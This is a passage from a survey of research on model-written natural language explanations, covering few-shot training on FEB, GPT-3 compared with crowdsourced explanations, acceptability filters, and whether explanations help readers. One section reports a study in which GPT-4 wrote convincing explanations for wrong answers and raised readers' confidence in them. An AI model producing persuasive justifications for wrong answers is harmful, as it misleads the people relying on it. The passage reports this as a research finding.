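SBIC's annotators had recorded which group a post targets and what stereotype it implies, and Marasović and colleagues wrote rules to turn these notes into explanations in full sentences. The group "women" and the stereotype "can't drive" became "This post is offensive because it implies that women can't drive." An offensive post aimed at an individual got "This post is a personal attack." Every harmless post got the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive."

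Each training set has 48 examples, divided equally among the labels for every task except ECQA. In early trials, models trained on 48 examples did at least slightly better than guessing on all four tasks. With so few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones the model trains on, so the researchers averaged results over 60 random splits of each dataset, testing on 350 examples in each split. They used the same training settings throughout, since tuning them for each split would have required extra labelled data.

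### How to word the examples

The researchers fine-tuned models on the 48 examples, which means that they continued the training of an existing model. Their idea was that a model learns more from a few examples if they look like text from its earlier training. T5's earlier training included filling gaps in text and a range of tasks written out as text, so they compared three formats:

- **Fill in the blanks:** the input contains two blanks joined by "because", one for the label and one for the explanation.
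- **Similar task:** the input copies the format of whichever task in T5's earlier training is most like the new one. For e-SNLI, this gives the WT5 format.
- **Question:** the input asks a short question. The researchers used this format with UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on many question-answering datasets.

The table gives label accuracy for models with about 200 million parameters.

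| Task | Fill in the blanks | Similar task | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 75.1% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| ECQA | 27.6% | 38.3% | 41.4% |
| ComVE | 49.0% | 55.9% | 67.3% |
| SBIC | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.5% |
| Average | 54.1% | 59.6% | 62.8% |

In the winning format, the input is a question that starts with "explain what is", followed by the text, with a tag before each part of the text. For ComVE, the question is "explain what is more nonsensical?", and the two sentences are tagged "choice1:" and "choice2:". For SBIC, the question is "explain what is this?", and the tag is "post:". The output always has the form "[label] because [explanation]", such as "choice2 because you can't drive a computer" for the gas station example. ECQA already consists of questions, so it kept UnifiedQA's usual multiple-choice format.

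Small changes in wording had large effects. Without the tags "premise:" and "hypothesis:", accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 75.0% to 40.7%, presumably because nothing showed which sentence was which. Starting the question with "Is" instead of "What is" lowered accuracy to 66.6%.

The question format was used with a different model, UnifiedQA, so the comparison doesn't show that questions are the best format. When the researchers tried very similar questions with plain T5, its average accuracy, calculated from their results, was 59.0%, slightly below the similar-task format. The advantage of the winning combination therefore seems to come from UnifiedQA's extra training, especially on ComVE, where plain T5 scored only 54.5%.

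The models had also been trained on some of these tasks before. T5's earlier training included MultiNLI's inference labels. Solano, Camburu and colleagues (2023) add in *SPARSEFIT* that UnifiedQA had been trained on CommonsenseQA, the source of ECQA's questions. For these two tasks, the 48 examples may have taught the models more about explaining than about choosing a label.

One of Solano and colleagues' experiments supports this. They fine-tuned T5 on FEB's e-SNLI examples but updated only its normalization layers, a tiny share of its parameters. It chose the right label 86.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% when they updated everything, but it almost never wrote an explanation. They suggest that such a small update doesn't change the model's original behaviour, which was to output only a label.

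### How plausible were the explanations?

Marasović and colleagues followed the rating procedure of *e-ViL*, which scores from 0 to 100 how well an explanation justifies the answer. For each model and task, three people rated each of 360 explanations.

The researchers fine-tuned T5 for e-SNLI and UnifiedQA for the other tasks, each in three sizes. They also tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, by putting 28 to 45 of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Running a single prompt format cost $1,050, so they did not search for a better one.

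| Source of explanations | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters | 16.7 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 58.0 | 28.5 |
| 770 million | 32.7 | 30.3 | 25.6 | 61.8 | 37.6 |
| 2.8 billion (UnifiedQA-3B) | 41.6 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 42.2 | 72.7 | 50.6 |
| People | 77.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 76.3 |

Larger models wrote more plausible explanations on every task, but GPT-3 was still 25.7 points behind people on average. (The paper's conclusion puts the gap at 27.7, which is a misprint.)

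The SBIC scores make the models look better than they are. Explanations of harmless posts scored about 94, whether people or models wrote them, because a model only has to repeat one stock sentence. The smallest model scored 94.6 on harmless posts and 21.4 on offensive ones. If only offensive posts count for SBIC, GPT-3's average over the four tasks falls to 45.6 and the human average to 72.6, as calculated from the paper's table. The gap between GPT-3 and humans hardly changes, at 27.0 points, but GPT-3's average is then below the middle of the scale. UnifiedQA-3B's average falls further, from 43.4 to 35.8.

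Scores on e-SNLI also varied widely around the average, depending on the label. GPT-3 scored 66.0 on neutral pairs but only 27.1 on entailment, the same as UnifiedQA-3B and no better than the 770-million-parameter model. People's explanations also scored lowest on entailment, at 63.5, as they had when Camburu and colleagues graded e-SNLI.

Raters saw only explanations of correct predictions, which favours GPT-3 in the comparison with the smaller models. On e-SNLI, GPT-3 chose the right label 65.4% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. If explanations of wrong answers counted as zero, as they do in *e-ViL*'s overall score, the average plausibility scores over the four tasks would be roughly 35 for GPT-3 and 34 for the smaller model. These averages are estimates, made by multiplying each plausibility score by the accuracy on that task.

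The ECQA ratings are the least certain. The researchers had to drop the step in which raters answer the question themselves, because they could not teach crowdworkers to choose among several likely answers. Agreement on GPT-3's ECQA explanations was also low, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.12 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The score of 45.1 would probably be similar in a repeat, because random disagreement mostly averages out over 360 examples. But if raters hardly agree on which explanations are good, it's unclear what the score measures.

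Marasović and colleagues did not test faithfulness. They called the explanations of self-rationalizing models "arguably more faithful" than explanations added afterwards, but their ratings can't support this, because raters judged only whether the text justified the answer. As with WT5, the model also produces the label before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the label.

### ZARA: learning from the model's own explanations

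When only 48 human explanations are available, the model can generate more training data. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) tried this on FEB in *ZARA*. They had noticed that when people found a model's explanation plausible, the model's answer was usually right. One exception was an ECQA question about a man who stayed on an object made for people to relax in. The model answered "couch" and gave a reasonable argument, but the gold label was "bed". Still, the pattern suggested that filtering for plausible explanations would also select mostly correct answers.

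The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the 48 examples.
2. Have it label and explain about 350 new inputs that come without labels.
3. Turn each result into a natural language inference problem, and have three existing inference models score it.
4. Add the results with high scores to the training set, and train the original model again on the larger set.

The third step depends on the task. For ComVE, the explanation becomes the premise and the sentence that the model labeled nonsensical becomes the hypothesis. If the explanation is "You can't drive a computer" and the sentence is "I drove my computer to the gas station", the inference models should classify the pair as a contradiction. For ECQA, the explanation should instead entail the chosen answer.

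The second round of training raised label accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model size. With UnifiedQA-3B, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.7% on ComVE, from 71.7% to 76.1% on SBIC, from 87.4% to 89.5% on e-SNLI and from 65.9% to 70.0% on ECQA. Accuracy fell only for the smallest model on ECQA, from 41.4% to 39.5%. The filter accepted only about 13 of that model's explanations per split, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra training made it lose some of its common sense.

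The explanations themselves may not have improved. Chen and colleagues used BERTScore to compare them with human explanations, and the scores rose by 2.2 to 4.9 points for the largest model. But FEB gives an explanation a BERTScore of zero if the label is wrong, so the average rises whenever accuracy does. Dividing the score by the accuracy gives the average for correct answers alone, which barely changed. It rose from 91.0 to 91.7 on ComVE and fell from 89.5 to 88.9 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations from the first round of training but not from the improved model, so ZARA doesn't show that the gap to human explanations narrowed.

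ZARA also needs more labelled data than the 48 examples suggest, because its three inference models had trained on MultiNLI.

### Has the gap to human explanations closed?

Later models wrote better explanations after the same amount of training. Solano and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on FEB's splits and rated the results on the same scale. Its explanations averaged 36.1 when they updated all the parameters and 63.3 when they updated about 8% of them. GPT-3, which is 25 times larger, averaged 50.6.

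The scales are probably comparable, since Solano and colleagues gave a fully fine-tuned 770-million-parameter T5 an average of 36.9, close to the 37.6 in the original study. But they rated only 30 explanations per task, all for correct answers. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 was right about 40% of the time (guessing would give 33%), so the ratings exclude its explanations for most answers. The researchers also did not rate human explanations alongside the model's.

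A few dozen examples can be nearly as good as a very large training set, at least for explaining unfamiliar data. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo on explanations from one dataset and had people rate their explanations on three others, including a fact-checking dataset. OLMo scored 63.1 after training on just 48 fact-checking examples, whose explanations GPT-3 had written, and 65.6 after training on the full dataset. T5 scored 67.9 with 192 examples from e-SNLI and 67.8 with all of e-SNLI. OLMo did worse with all of e-SNLI, scoring 40.8 compared with 64.3 for 384 examples.

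These small training sets took more human work than their size suggests. Yang and colleagues picked the examples from sets of 5,000 that already had explanations, after removing weak ones with a filter trained on human judgments. Again, raters saw only explanations of correct answers, with no human explanations for comparison.

Newer models often need no examples. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters explain their answers on ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI from instructions alone. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) compares explanations that models wrote with and without examples by giving them to classifiers as extra input. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o's explanations raised accuracy by 17.1 points when written with a few examples and by 19.4 when written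 with none. The results varied too much for this difference to be meaningful, but there is no sign that the examples helped.

Human explanations raised accuracy by 29.0 points in the same test, so a gap remained on e-SNLI by this measure. Some of that gap may come from label leakage in the human explanations.

On ECQA's questions, the gap in plausibility had closed by 2024. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had the same pool of crowdworkers rate 500 explanations from each of several sources from one to five stars. Explanations by GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, averaged 3.20 stars, compared with 3.05 for ECQA's human explanations and 1.89 for those from CoS-E.

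GPT-3.5's small lead over ECQA may come from its prose. Raters judged 97% of its explanations well written, compared with 57% of ECQA's, but the human-written ones contained more new information and nearly always included arguments against the wrong choices. Brassard and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 improve the wording of some CoS-E explanations without adding to their content. The reworded versions averaged 2.06 stars, 0.17 higher than the originals, which is slightly more than GPT-3.5's 0.15 lead over ECQA.

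## Are model-written explanations as good as crowdsourced ones?

Whether model-written explanations are as good as crowdsourced ones depends on the crowdsourced dataset and the examples in the model's prompt. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) showed both effects with GPT-3. When the prompt contained good examples, crowdworkers strongly preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in CoS-E, were evenly split between GPT-3's and ECQA's, and slightly preferred e-SNLI's to GPT-3's.

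Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples with gold labels and explanations, followed by a new example with a gold label but no explanation. GPT-3, like the crowdworkers, therefore explained the dataset's answer rather than its own. In pilot studies, the researchers had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. Rating only explanations of correct predictions, as FEB did, avoids this problem but may make a model look better than it is.

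### GPT-3 against the crowd

For each dataset, workers compared GPT-3's explanations with the human ones on 250 test examples. Three workers judged each pair and could call it a tie. The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with crowdsourced explanations in GPT-3's prompt and then with explanations they wrote themselves.

| Human explanations | Who wrote the prompt's explanations | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
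|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

When GPT-3 was given crowdsourced examples, its explanations beat those in CoS-E, even though it sometimes copied junk from that dataset, such as "rivers flow trough valleys". Its explanations did not beat those in ECQA or e-SNLI. This agrees with the results from FEB, where GPT-3 was also given crowdsourced examples and its explanations scored well below those written by people.

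The researchers' own explanations were more careful than those in CoS-E. For a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, the answer is "meow". The CoS-E explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", while the researchers wrote "A cat can meow as a way to vocalize." Changing the examples in the prompt raised the preference for GPT-3 by 11 to 34 points, so the first comparison had partly measured the quality of the prompt.

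Even careful writers have trouble explaining labels they didn't choose. One of the researchers' examples is labeled contradiction. Its premise is that a red truck is behind some horses, and its hypothesis is that the horses are becoming suspicious of the speaker's apples. The researchers explained that a red truck doesn't imply that there are apples, which supports the label neutral instead.

The comparison with ECQA probably favours GPT-3. The researchers showed workers only the correct answer, to keep them from disputing it. But ECQA's explanations also cover why the other choices are wrong, so they mentioned options the workers couldn't see.

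### What makes an explanation acceptable?

Other workers rated each explanation on seven qualities. They first read the explanation alone and judged whether it was factual, grammatical, and general enough to be called true or false without more context. They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added new information, supported the label, and contained the right amount of information. In a separate round, workers judged whether it was acceptable overall.

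The table gives average ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. For a yes-or-no quality, 0 means half the votes were yes, and 0.5 means three-quarters were. For the amount of information, 0 is ideal, and a positive score means too much. GPT-3's prompts contained the researchers' explanations.

| Quality | GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3, SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General enough to judge | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
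| Factual | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grammatical | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Adds new information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Supports the label | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Amount of information | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Acceptable | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-3's explanations were well written but often gave little information. For a question about the state of a person's bladder immediately after peeing, GPT-3 wrote "After peeing, the bladder is empty", which only restates the answer. *REV* (2022) reports a similar pattern on CoS-E's questions, where a model's explanations generally supported the label but added little to it.

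These ratings don't closely match the direct comparisons. About 85% of the votes on e-SNLI's explanations were "acceptable", compared with about 50% for GPT-3's, yet e-SNLI led by only nine points when workers chose between the two. ECQA tied with GPT-3 in the direct comparison but got much lower acceptability ratings, possibly because workers had instructions to ignore small grammar and spelling mistakes, which are common in ECQA, when making the direct comparison.

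No single quality explains acceptability. Grammar had the highest rank correlation with it, at 0.31, followed by generality (0.25), support for the label (0.22), factuality (0.17), amount of information (0.16) and new information (0.05).

The order of these correlations may be misleading because they pool all five sources. CoS-E scored badly on grammar and on almost everything else, so it alone could account for much of the grammar correlation. ECQA had the most new information but only middling acceptability, which would lower the correlation for new information even if workers valued it.

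Raters can also prefer false explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, people gave their highest ratings to explanations that could not have been accurate about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked.

### Generating five explanations and choosing one

Wiegreffe and colleagues next set a stricter standard, counting an explanation as acceptable only if all three workers accepted it. GPT-3's "greedy" explanations, generated by picking the most probable token at each step, met this standard for 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the inference pairs.

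The researchers then had GPT-3 write four more explanations of each example, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. These were worse on average, and only 25.1% and 11.3% of them met the standard. But for 79.5% of the commonsense questions and 51.2% of the inference pairs, at least one of the five explanations did. The remaining problem was to find it, and they trained a filter to do so:

1. GPT-3 writes five explanations for each of about 1,000 training examples per task.
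2. Three workers judge whether each explanation is acceptable, which gives about 15,000 yes-or-no votes per task.
3. T0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, learns to predict these judgments from the example, its gold label and the explanation. In training, two yes votes out of three are enough.
4. For a new example, GPT-3 writes five explanations, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted acceptability.

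The next table shows how often all three workers accepted the chosen explanation.

| Way of choosing | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| The explanation GPT-3 finds most probable | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice among the five | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The full filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities by 7.9 and 6.7 points on the two tasks, or about a quarter and a third of the possible improvement. With 250 test examples per task, that is roughly 20 and 17 more acceptable explanations.

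Some of the numbers are noisy. For about 97% of the commonsense questions, the most probable explanation is the same as the greedy one, yet the paper reports acceptability of 52.0% for the most probable explanations and 46.3% for the greedy ones. Most of that difference must come from something other than the text, presumably a second set of votes. When workers who had not taken part in the earlier rounds judged the SNLI explanations, the filter's gain shrank to 3.4 points (35.0% versus 31.6% without it). The filter probably helps, but the size of its effect is less certain than the main table suggests.

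The filter selected explanations for their content as well as their fluency. On the 156 commonsense questions where it rejected the greedy explanation, the average rating for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and support for the label rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. The 91 changed explanations for SNLI showed the same pattern. The workers whose votes trained the filter therefore seem to have valued new information, despite the correlation of 0.05.

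Filtering also changed the direct comparisons with human explanations. Workers now preferred GPT-3's explanations to CoS-E's 93.5% of the time and to ECQA's 70.1% of the time. Against e-SNLI, GPT-3 rose only from 40.7% to 43.2%, and workers still preferred the human explanations more often (49.9%). Workers hardly agreed on which explanation was better in individual ECQA comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05, barely above chance). They may still have preferred GPT-3 overall, but a single judgment is weak evidence about which explanation in a pair is better.

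### From writing explanations to judging them

With this method, crowdworkers only approve or reject explanations, whereas for e-SNLI they wrote them. A worker took 35 to 39 seconds to judge a set of five explanations and earned $0.20 per set. The votes for training the filter cost about $600 per task, not counting platform fees, qualifying exams or the use of GPT-3. Using one vote per explanation instead of three would cut this to about $200 with little loss in performance, since a filter trained on single votes reached 57.4% on CommonsenseQA and 38.5% on SNLI.

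Judgments are also easier to check than written explanations. Two workers can write different explanations that are both good, but if one worker often votes differently from everyone else, the researchers can remove that worker's votes.

The main drawback is that a judge can't repair an explanation or supply a missing reason. For 18% of the commonsense questions and nearly half of the inference pairs, none of GPT-3's five attempts satisfied all three workers. The prompts also still needed human-written examples. The researchers wrote only 115 per dataset themselves, but the quality of these examples mattered a great deal.

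People who write an explanation have to think of a reason themselves, whereas people who judge a model's explanation start from its argument and may be swayed by it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that model arguments shifted people's judgments in 3,000 ratings of 200 question-answer pairs, even on common sense, where people are supposed to be the experts. The votes also record only which explanations people accept, so a filter trained on them selects for plausibility, not faithfulness.

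People can instead write the first draft and leave the editing to a model. Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, on a task where the explanation has to make an unlikely outcome believable. In one story, the power fails during a concert, yet people dance in a well-lit room. A crowdworker wrote "Suddenly, they found the light switch." GPT-4, on its own, wrote that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight. When GPT-4 expanded the worker's explanation, it wrote that the band's manager used a flashlight to find the circuit breaker and restored the power.

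On outcomes of social situations, raters were almost evenly split between purely human explanations (30.8%) and purely GPT-4 ones (32.4%), with ties making up the rest. They preferred human drafts expanded by GPT-4 over purely GPT-4 explanations by 43.2% to 20.0%. When GPT-4 expanded its own explanations, raters preferred the expanded versions over the originals by a smaller margin, 33.8% to 21.2%, so the human ideas seem to account for part of the improvement.

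For unlikely story endings, the expanded human drafts led GPT-4's own explanations by only 28.4% to 23.0%. This lead disappeared when GPT-4 received the same detailed instructions as the workers, but the lead on social situations remained. Length may explain part of the preference, since the expanded drafts averaged 78 tokens, while GPT-4's own explanations averaged about 26 for social outcomes and 38 for story endings.

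Models can also judge explanations. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) found that ChatGPT's judgments were close to people's when it compared human-written explanations with each other.

### Good explanations for answers the model got wrong

In an appendix, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 explains an answer better when it would have chosen that answer itself. They had it answer the test questions separately, without explanations, and it got 50.8% of the commonsense questions and 46% of the inference pairs right. They then split the ratings of its explanations by whether it had answered the question correctly.

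On CommonsenseQA, acceptability averaged 0.5 whether GPT-3 had been right or wrong. On SNLI, it averaged −0.1 where GPT-3 had been right and 0.1 where it had been wrong. Some other ratings did differ. On CommonsenseQA, support for the label averaged 0.7 where GPT-3 had been right and 0.3 where it had been wrong, but this had no visible effect on acceptability.

GPT-3 could therefore write equally acceptable explanations for answers it would not have given. Readers can't infer from a sensible explanation that the model would choose that answer on its own, let alone for the stated reason. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 may store enough facts about several answer choices to write a reasonable case for more than one. They advised against using its explanations in real applications until researchers understood this better.

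Every explanation in this test supported the gold label, though, so the result doesn't show how convincing GPT-3's explanations are when its answers are wrong. ZARA, which tested models' explanations of their own predictions, found that plausible explanations usually came with correct answers.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) had models explain wrong answers to ECQA questions. Crowdworkers rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Those from Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10, which was statistically significant but of little practical importance. GPT-4's result suggests that a good enough explanation can make a wrong answer look right.

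### How later models compare

Model-written explanations improved quickly after the first trained models. In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that people considered T5's explanations much less useful than crowdsourced ones. By 2024, crowdworkers rated GPT-3.5's explanations slightly higher than the human-written ones in ECQA. In later comparisons, models mostly matched or beat people on persuasiveness and detail, but people still have some advantages in brevity, variety and usefulness for natural language inference.

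In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), six people rated explanations of whether rumours were true and what stance posts took towards them. On a five-point scale, model-written explanations scored higher than experts' for persuasiveness (4.12 to 3.67) and informativeness (4.13 to 3.81), but lower for conciseness (3.76 to 4.16). Soundness was nearly equal (3.67 to 3.63), so the models' explanations were more persuasive but not noticeably better reasoned. The test covered only ten claims.

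Studies of moral judgment raise the same question about style. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the philosopher and advice columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah. In their other experiment, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants.

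In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style.

Experts may rate model-written text less favorably. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, published in March 2026, physicians rated answers to difficult medical questions without knowing who had written them. Human answers scored higher than model answers for reliability, clarity and new information, although both had a median overall score of 4 out of 5. These were full answers rather than explanations of a label, and only 25 of the 100 ratings were of human answers.

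*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* found that human explanations helped classifiers more than model-written ones on e-SNLI, but that model-written ones helped more on HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims. The e-SNLI comparison was uneven because the models were told not to hint at the label, while e-SNLI's crowdworkers had no such rule.

More recently, Dhaini and colleagues put explanations only in the worked examples of a prompt, where the labels were already visible, so leakage can't explain their result. They tried five ways of choosing the examples. Human explanations gave the best average accuracy on e-SNLI with all five, while model-written ones gave the best on ECQA with three. With randomly chosen examples, e-SNLI accuracy was almost 12 points lower with explanations from o3-mini, which had worked best for detecting sarcasm, than with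 human ones. Human explanations may show where SNLI's annotators drew the line between neutral and contradiction, which is partly a matter of convention.

Model-written explanations can work about as well as human ones for predicting how people will disagree. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) had language models estimate how 100 people would divide over the label of each of 341 inference pairs. GPT-4o's error, measured by KL divergence (0 is a perfect estimate), was 0.265 with no help, 0.187 with four human labels and their writers' explanations, and 0.192 when GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the same four labels. Some of the improvement came from the labels, but the content of the explanations also mattered, because in a test with Llama 3, explanations from other pairs with the same label made the estimates clearly worse.

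The human explanations were more varied than the models', and variety helps show why people disagree. Chen and colleagues also had one annotator check 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations. The rejected explanations were at least as useful for the estimates as the approved ones, perhaps because they were more diverse. The differences were tiny and depend on one person's judgment, but they suggest that keeping only approved explanations could discard useful ones.

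In *LiTEx*, models wrote explanations closer to human ones when given a list of the paper's eight kinds of reasoning than when given a plain prompt. Giving them highlights instead made the explanations longer but no closer to human ones.

### Training on model-written explanations

Language models may learn better from text written by other models than from text written by people. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on human-written answers with models fine-tuned on answers to the same questions from advanced models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Those trained on model-written answers consistently did better. The paper proposes that familiarity is the reason, since the models could already predict this text better than human text before training.

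*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) found similar evidence for prompts. It gave Claude models 3 to 300 worked examples, and model-written explanations generally led to better results than human-written ones. Both studies measured how well models did a task, so they don't show that the resulting explanations were better.

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on explanations for a range of language tasks improved the explanations it wrote for a task left out of its training. The study did not compare human-written with model-written training text.

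A model trained only to copy finished explanations learns to continue someone else's good text, but in use it must continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained smaller open models. They therefore used imitation learning methods that also train on the model's own attempts, with GPT-4 as the teacher. In human comparisons against GPT-4's explanations, this raised the smaller models' win rate by 10 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

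## Do the explanations help the people who read them?

An explanation can help readers answer the question better, learn something they can use on other questions, know when to reject the model's answer, or feel satisfied. Experiments show that satisfaction is by far the easiest of these to produce. In most studies, readers who saw an explanation accepted the model's answer more often, which helped them only when the answer was right.

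### Do readers answer more questions correctly?

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had crowdworkers answer a question, read a model's explanation without seeing the model's answer, and then answer again. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and OBQA, which has multiple-choice science questions. The researchers avoided natural language inference and CommonsenseQA because people already do well on them without help. GPT-3 and two versions of T5 wrote the explanations for their own answers, which were right 56% to 67% of the time.

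Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. An explanation was "useful" if the workers were wrong before reading it and right afterwards.

| Outcome | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Useful: wrong before, right after | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful: wrong after | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsure: right before and after | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The share of useful explanations looks very low, partly because an explanation can't count as useful if the workers already knew the answer. Of the questions they first got wrong, workers corrected at least a third on StrategyQA and at least a fifth on OBQA after reading the explanations. The StrategyQA result is less impressive because anyone who changes a wrong answer there is bound to be right. The "not useful" row also combines questions that workers got wrong both times with questions that they got right before reading the explanation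 and wrong afterward, so the table doesn't show whether explanations raised or lowered accuracy overall.

Some explanations were useful even though they were false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation placed the start of that movement in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but the workers still changed their answer to yes, which is correct.

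The usual measures of quality hardly predicted which explanations would be useful. Usefulness had an association (0 is none, 1 is perfect) of 0.02 to 0.04 with whether the model's answer was right, and 0.04 to 0.06 with BERTScore similarity to a human explanation. The fully fine-tuned T5 model was the most accurate of the three on both datasets, yet it had the largest share of explanations that were not useful. On StrategyQA, 44.1% of its explanations were not useful, compared with 25.8% of GPT-3's.

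Workers also judged the StrategyQA explanations on eight properties, such as whether they were factual, concise and informative. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict usefulness, and a combination of six raised the odds that an explanation was useful by only about 15%. Support for the model's answer was one of the two properties that didn't contribute, presumably because a strong argument for a wrong answer misleads people. Plausibility ratings mostly measure this support, so a high rating is weak evidence that an explanation will help someone who doesn't know the answer.

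### Can readers use an explanation on other questions?

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether an explanation helps people answer related questions. GPT-3 wrote variations of the StrategyQA questions, and people checked them. Some variations reworded the original, some reversed its answer, and others called for similar reasoning. For example, one original question was whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and a variation was whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. The explanation for the original gave the Kremlin's area as 68 acres and Disneyland's as 85.

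Workers answered a variation of a question, read the explanation for the original question, and answered the variation again. Explanations that had been useful for the original question also improved answers to the variations, while the others often made those answers worse. Human-written explanations helped most.

This is weak evidence of learning, because the workers had the explanation in front of them and had to apply its facts but not remember them. Also, knowing the Kremlin's area helps only with questions about the Kremlin. The experiment didn't test whether reading a hundred explanations makes someone better at doing the task without them.

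The researchers then used the variations to train a model to write more useful explanations. Asking people to judge every attempt would have been too slow, so they used two small T5 models instead, one answering the variations with the explanation and the other without it. For each variation, an explanation scored 1 if it corrected a wrong answer, 0 if the answer was right either way, and −1 if the answer was wrong with the explanation. The most common score became the explanation's reward, called GEN-U. Its association with usefulness to people was 0.23, much higher than BERTScore's but still low.

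Training with this reward raised the fully fine-tuned T5's share of useful explanations on StrategyQA from 15.1% to 17.0%. The share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%, and the model's own accuracy fell by two points. The test set has only about 460 questions, so the increase is roughly nine useful explanations and could be due to chance. GPT-3 did better on both counts without this training.

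### Do readers know when to reject an answer?

People who use a model normally see both its answer and its explanation, and they have to decide whether to accept the answer. The answer is useful by itself, so measuring what the explanation adds requires a comparison group that sees only the answer.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran such a comparison with 1,626 participants on three tasks. Two tasks used highlights in product reviews. The third used free-text explanations for 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with about 100 people in each condition. The AI system got 65% of these questions right, about the same as people working alone. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations, so one researcher condensed explanations from a test-preparation book to at most two sentences and made up similar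 arguments for the wrong choices.

People who saw the system's recommendation and its confidence did better than people alone or the system alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. The explanation raised accuracy when the recommendation was right and lowered it when the recommendation was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations written by GPT-3.5. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each condition, judged whether claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool people. Accuracy rose from 59% with no help to 74% with GPT-3.5's answer and explanation. However, GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it. The group without help didn't see GPT-3.5's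 answers, so some of the gain may come from the answers rather than the explanations.

More recent experiments have used newer models and mostly avoided this problem:

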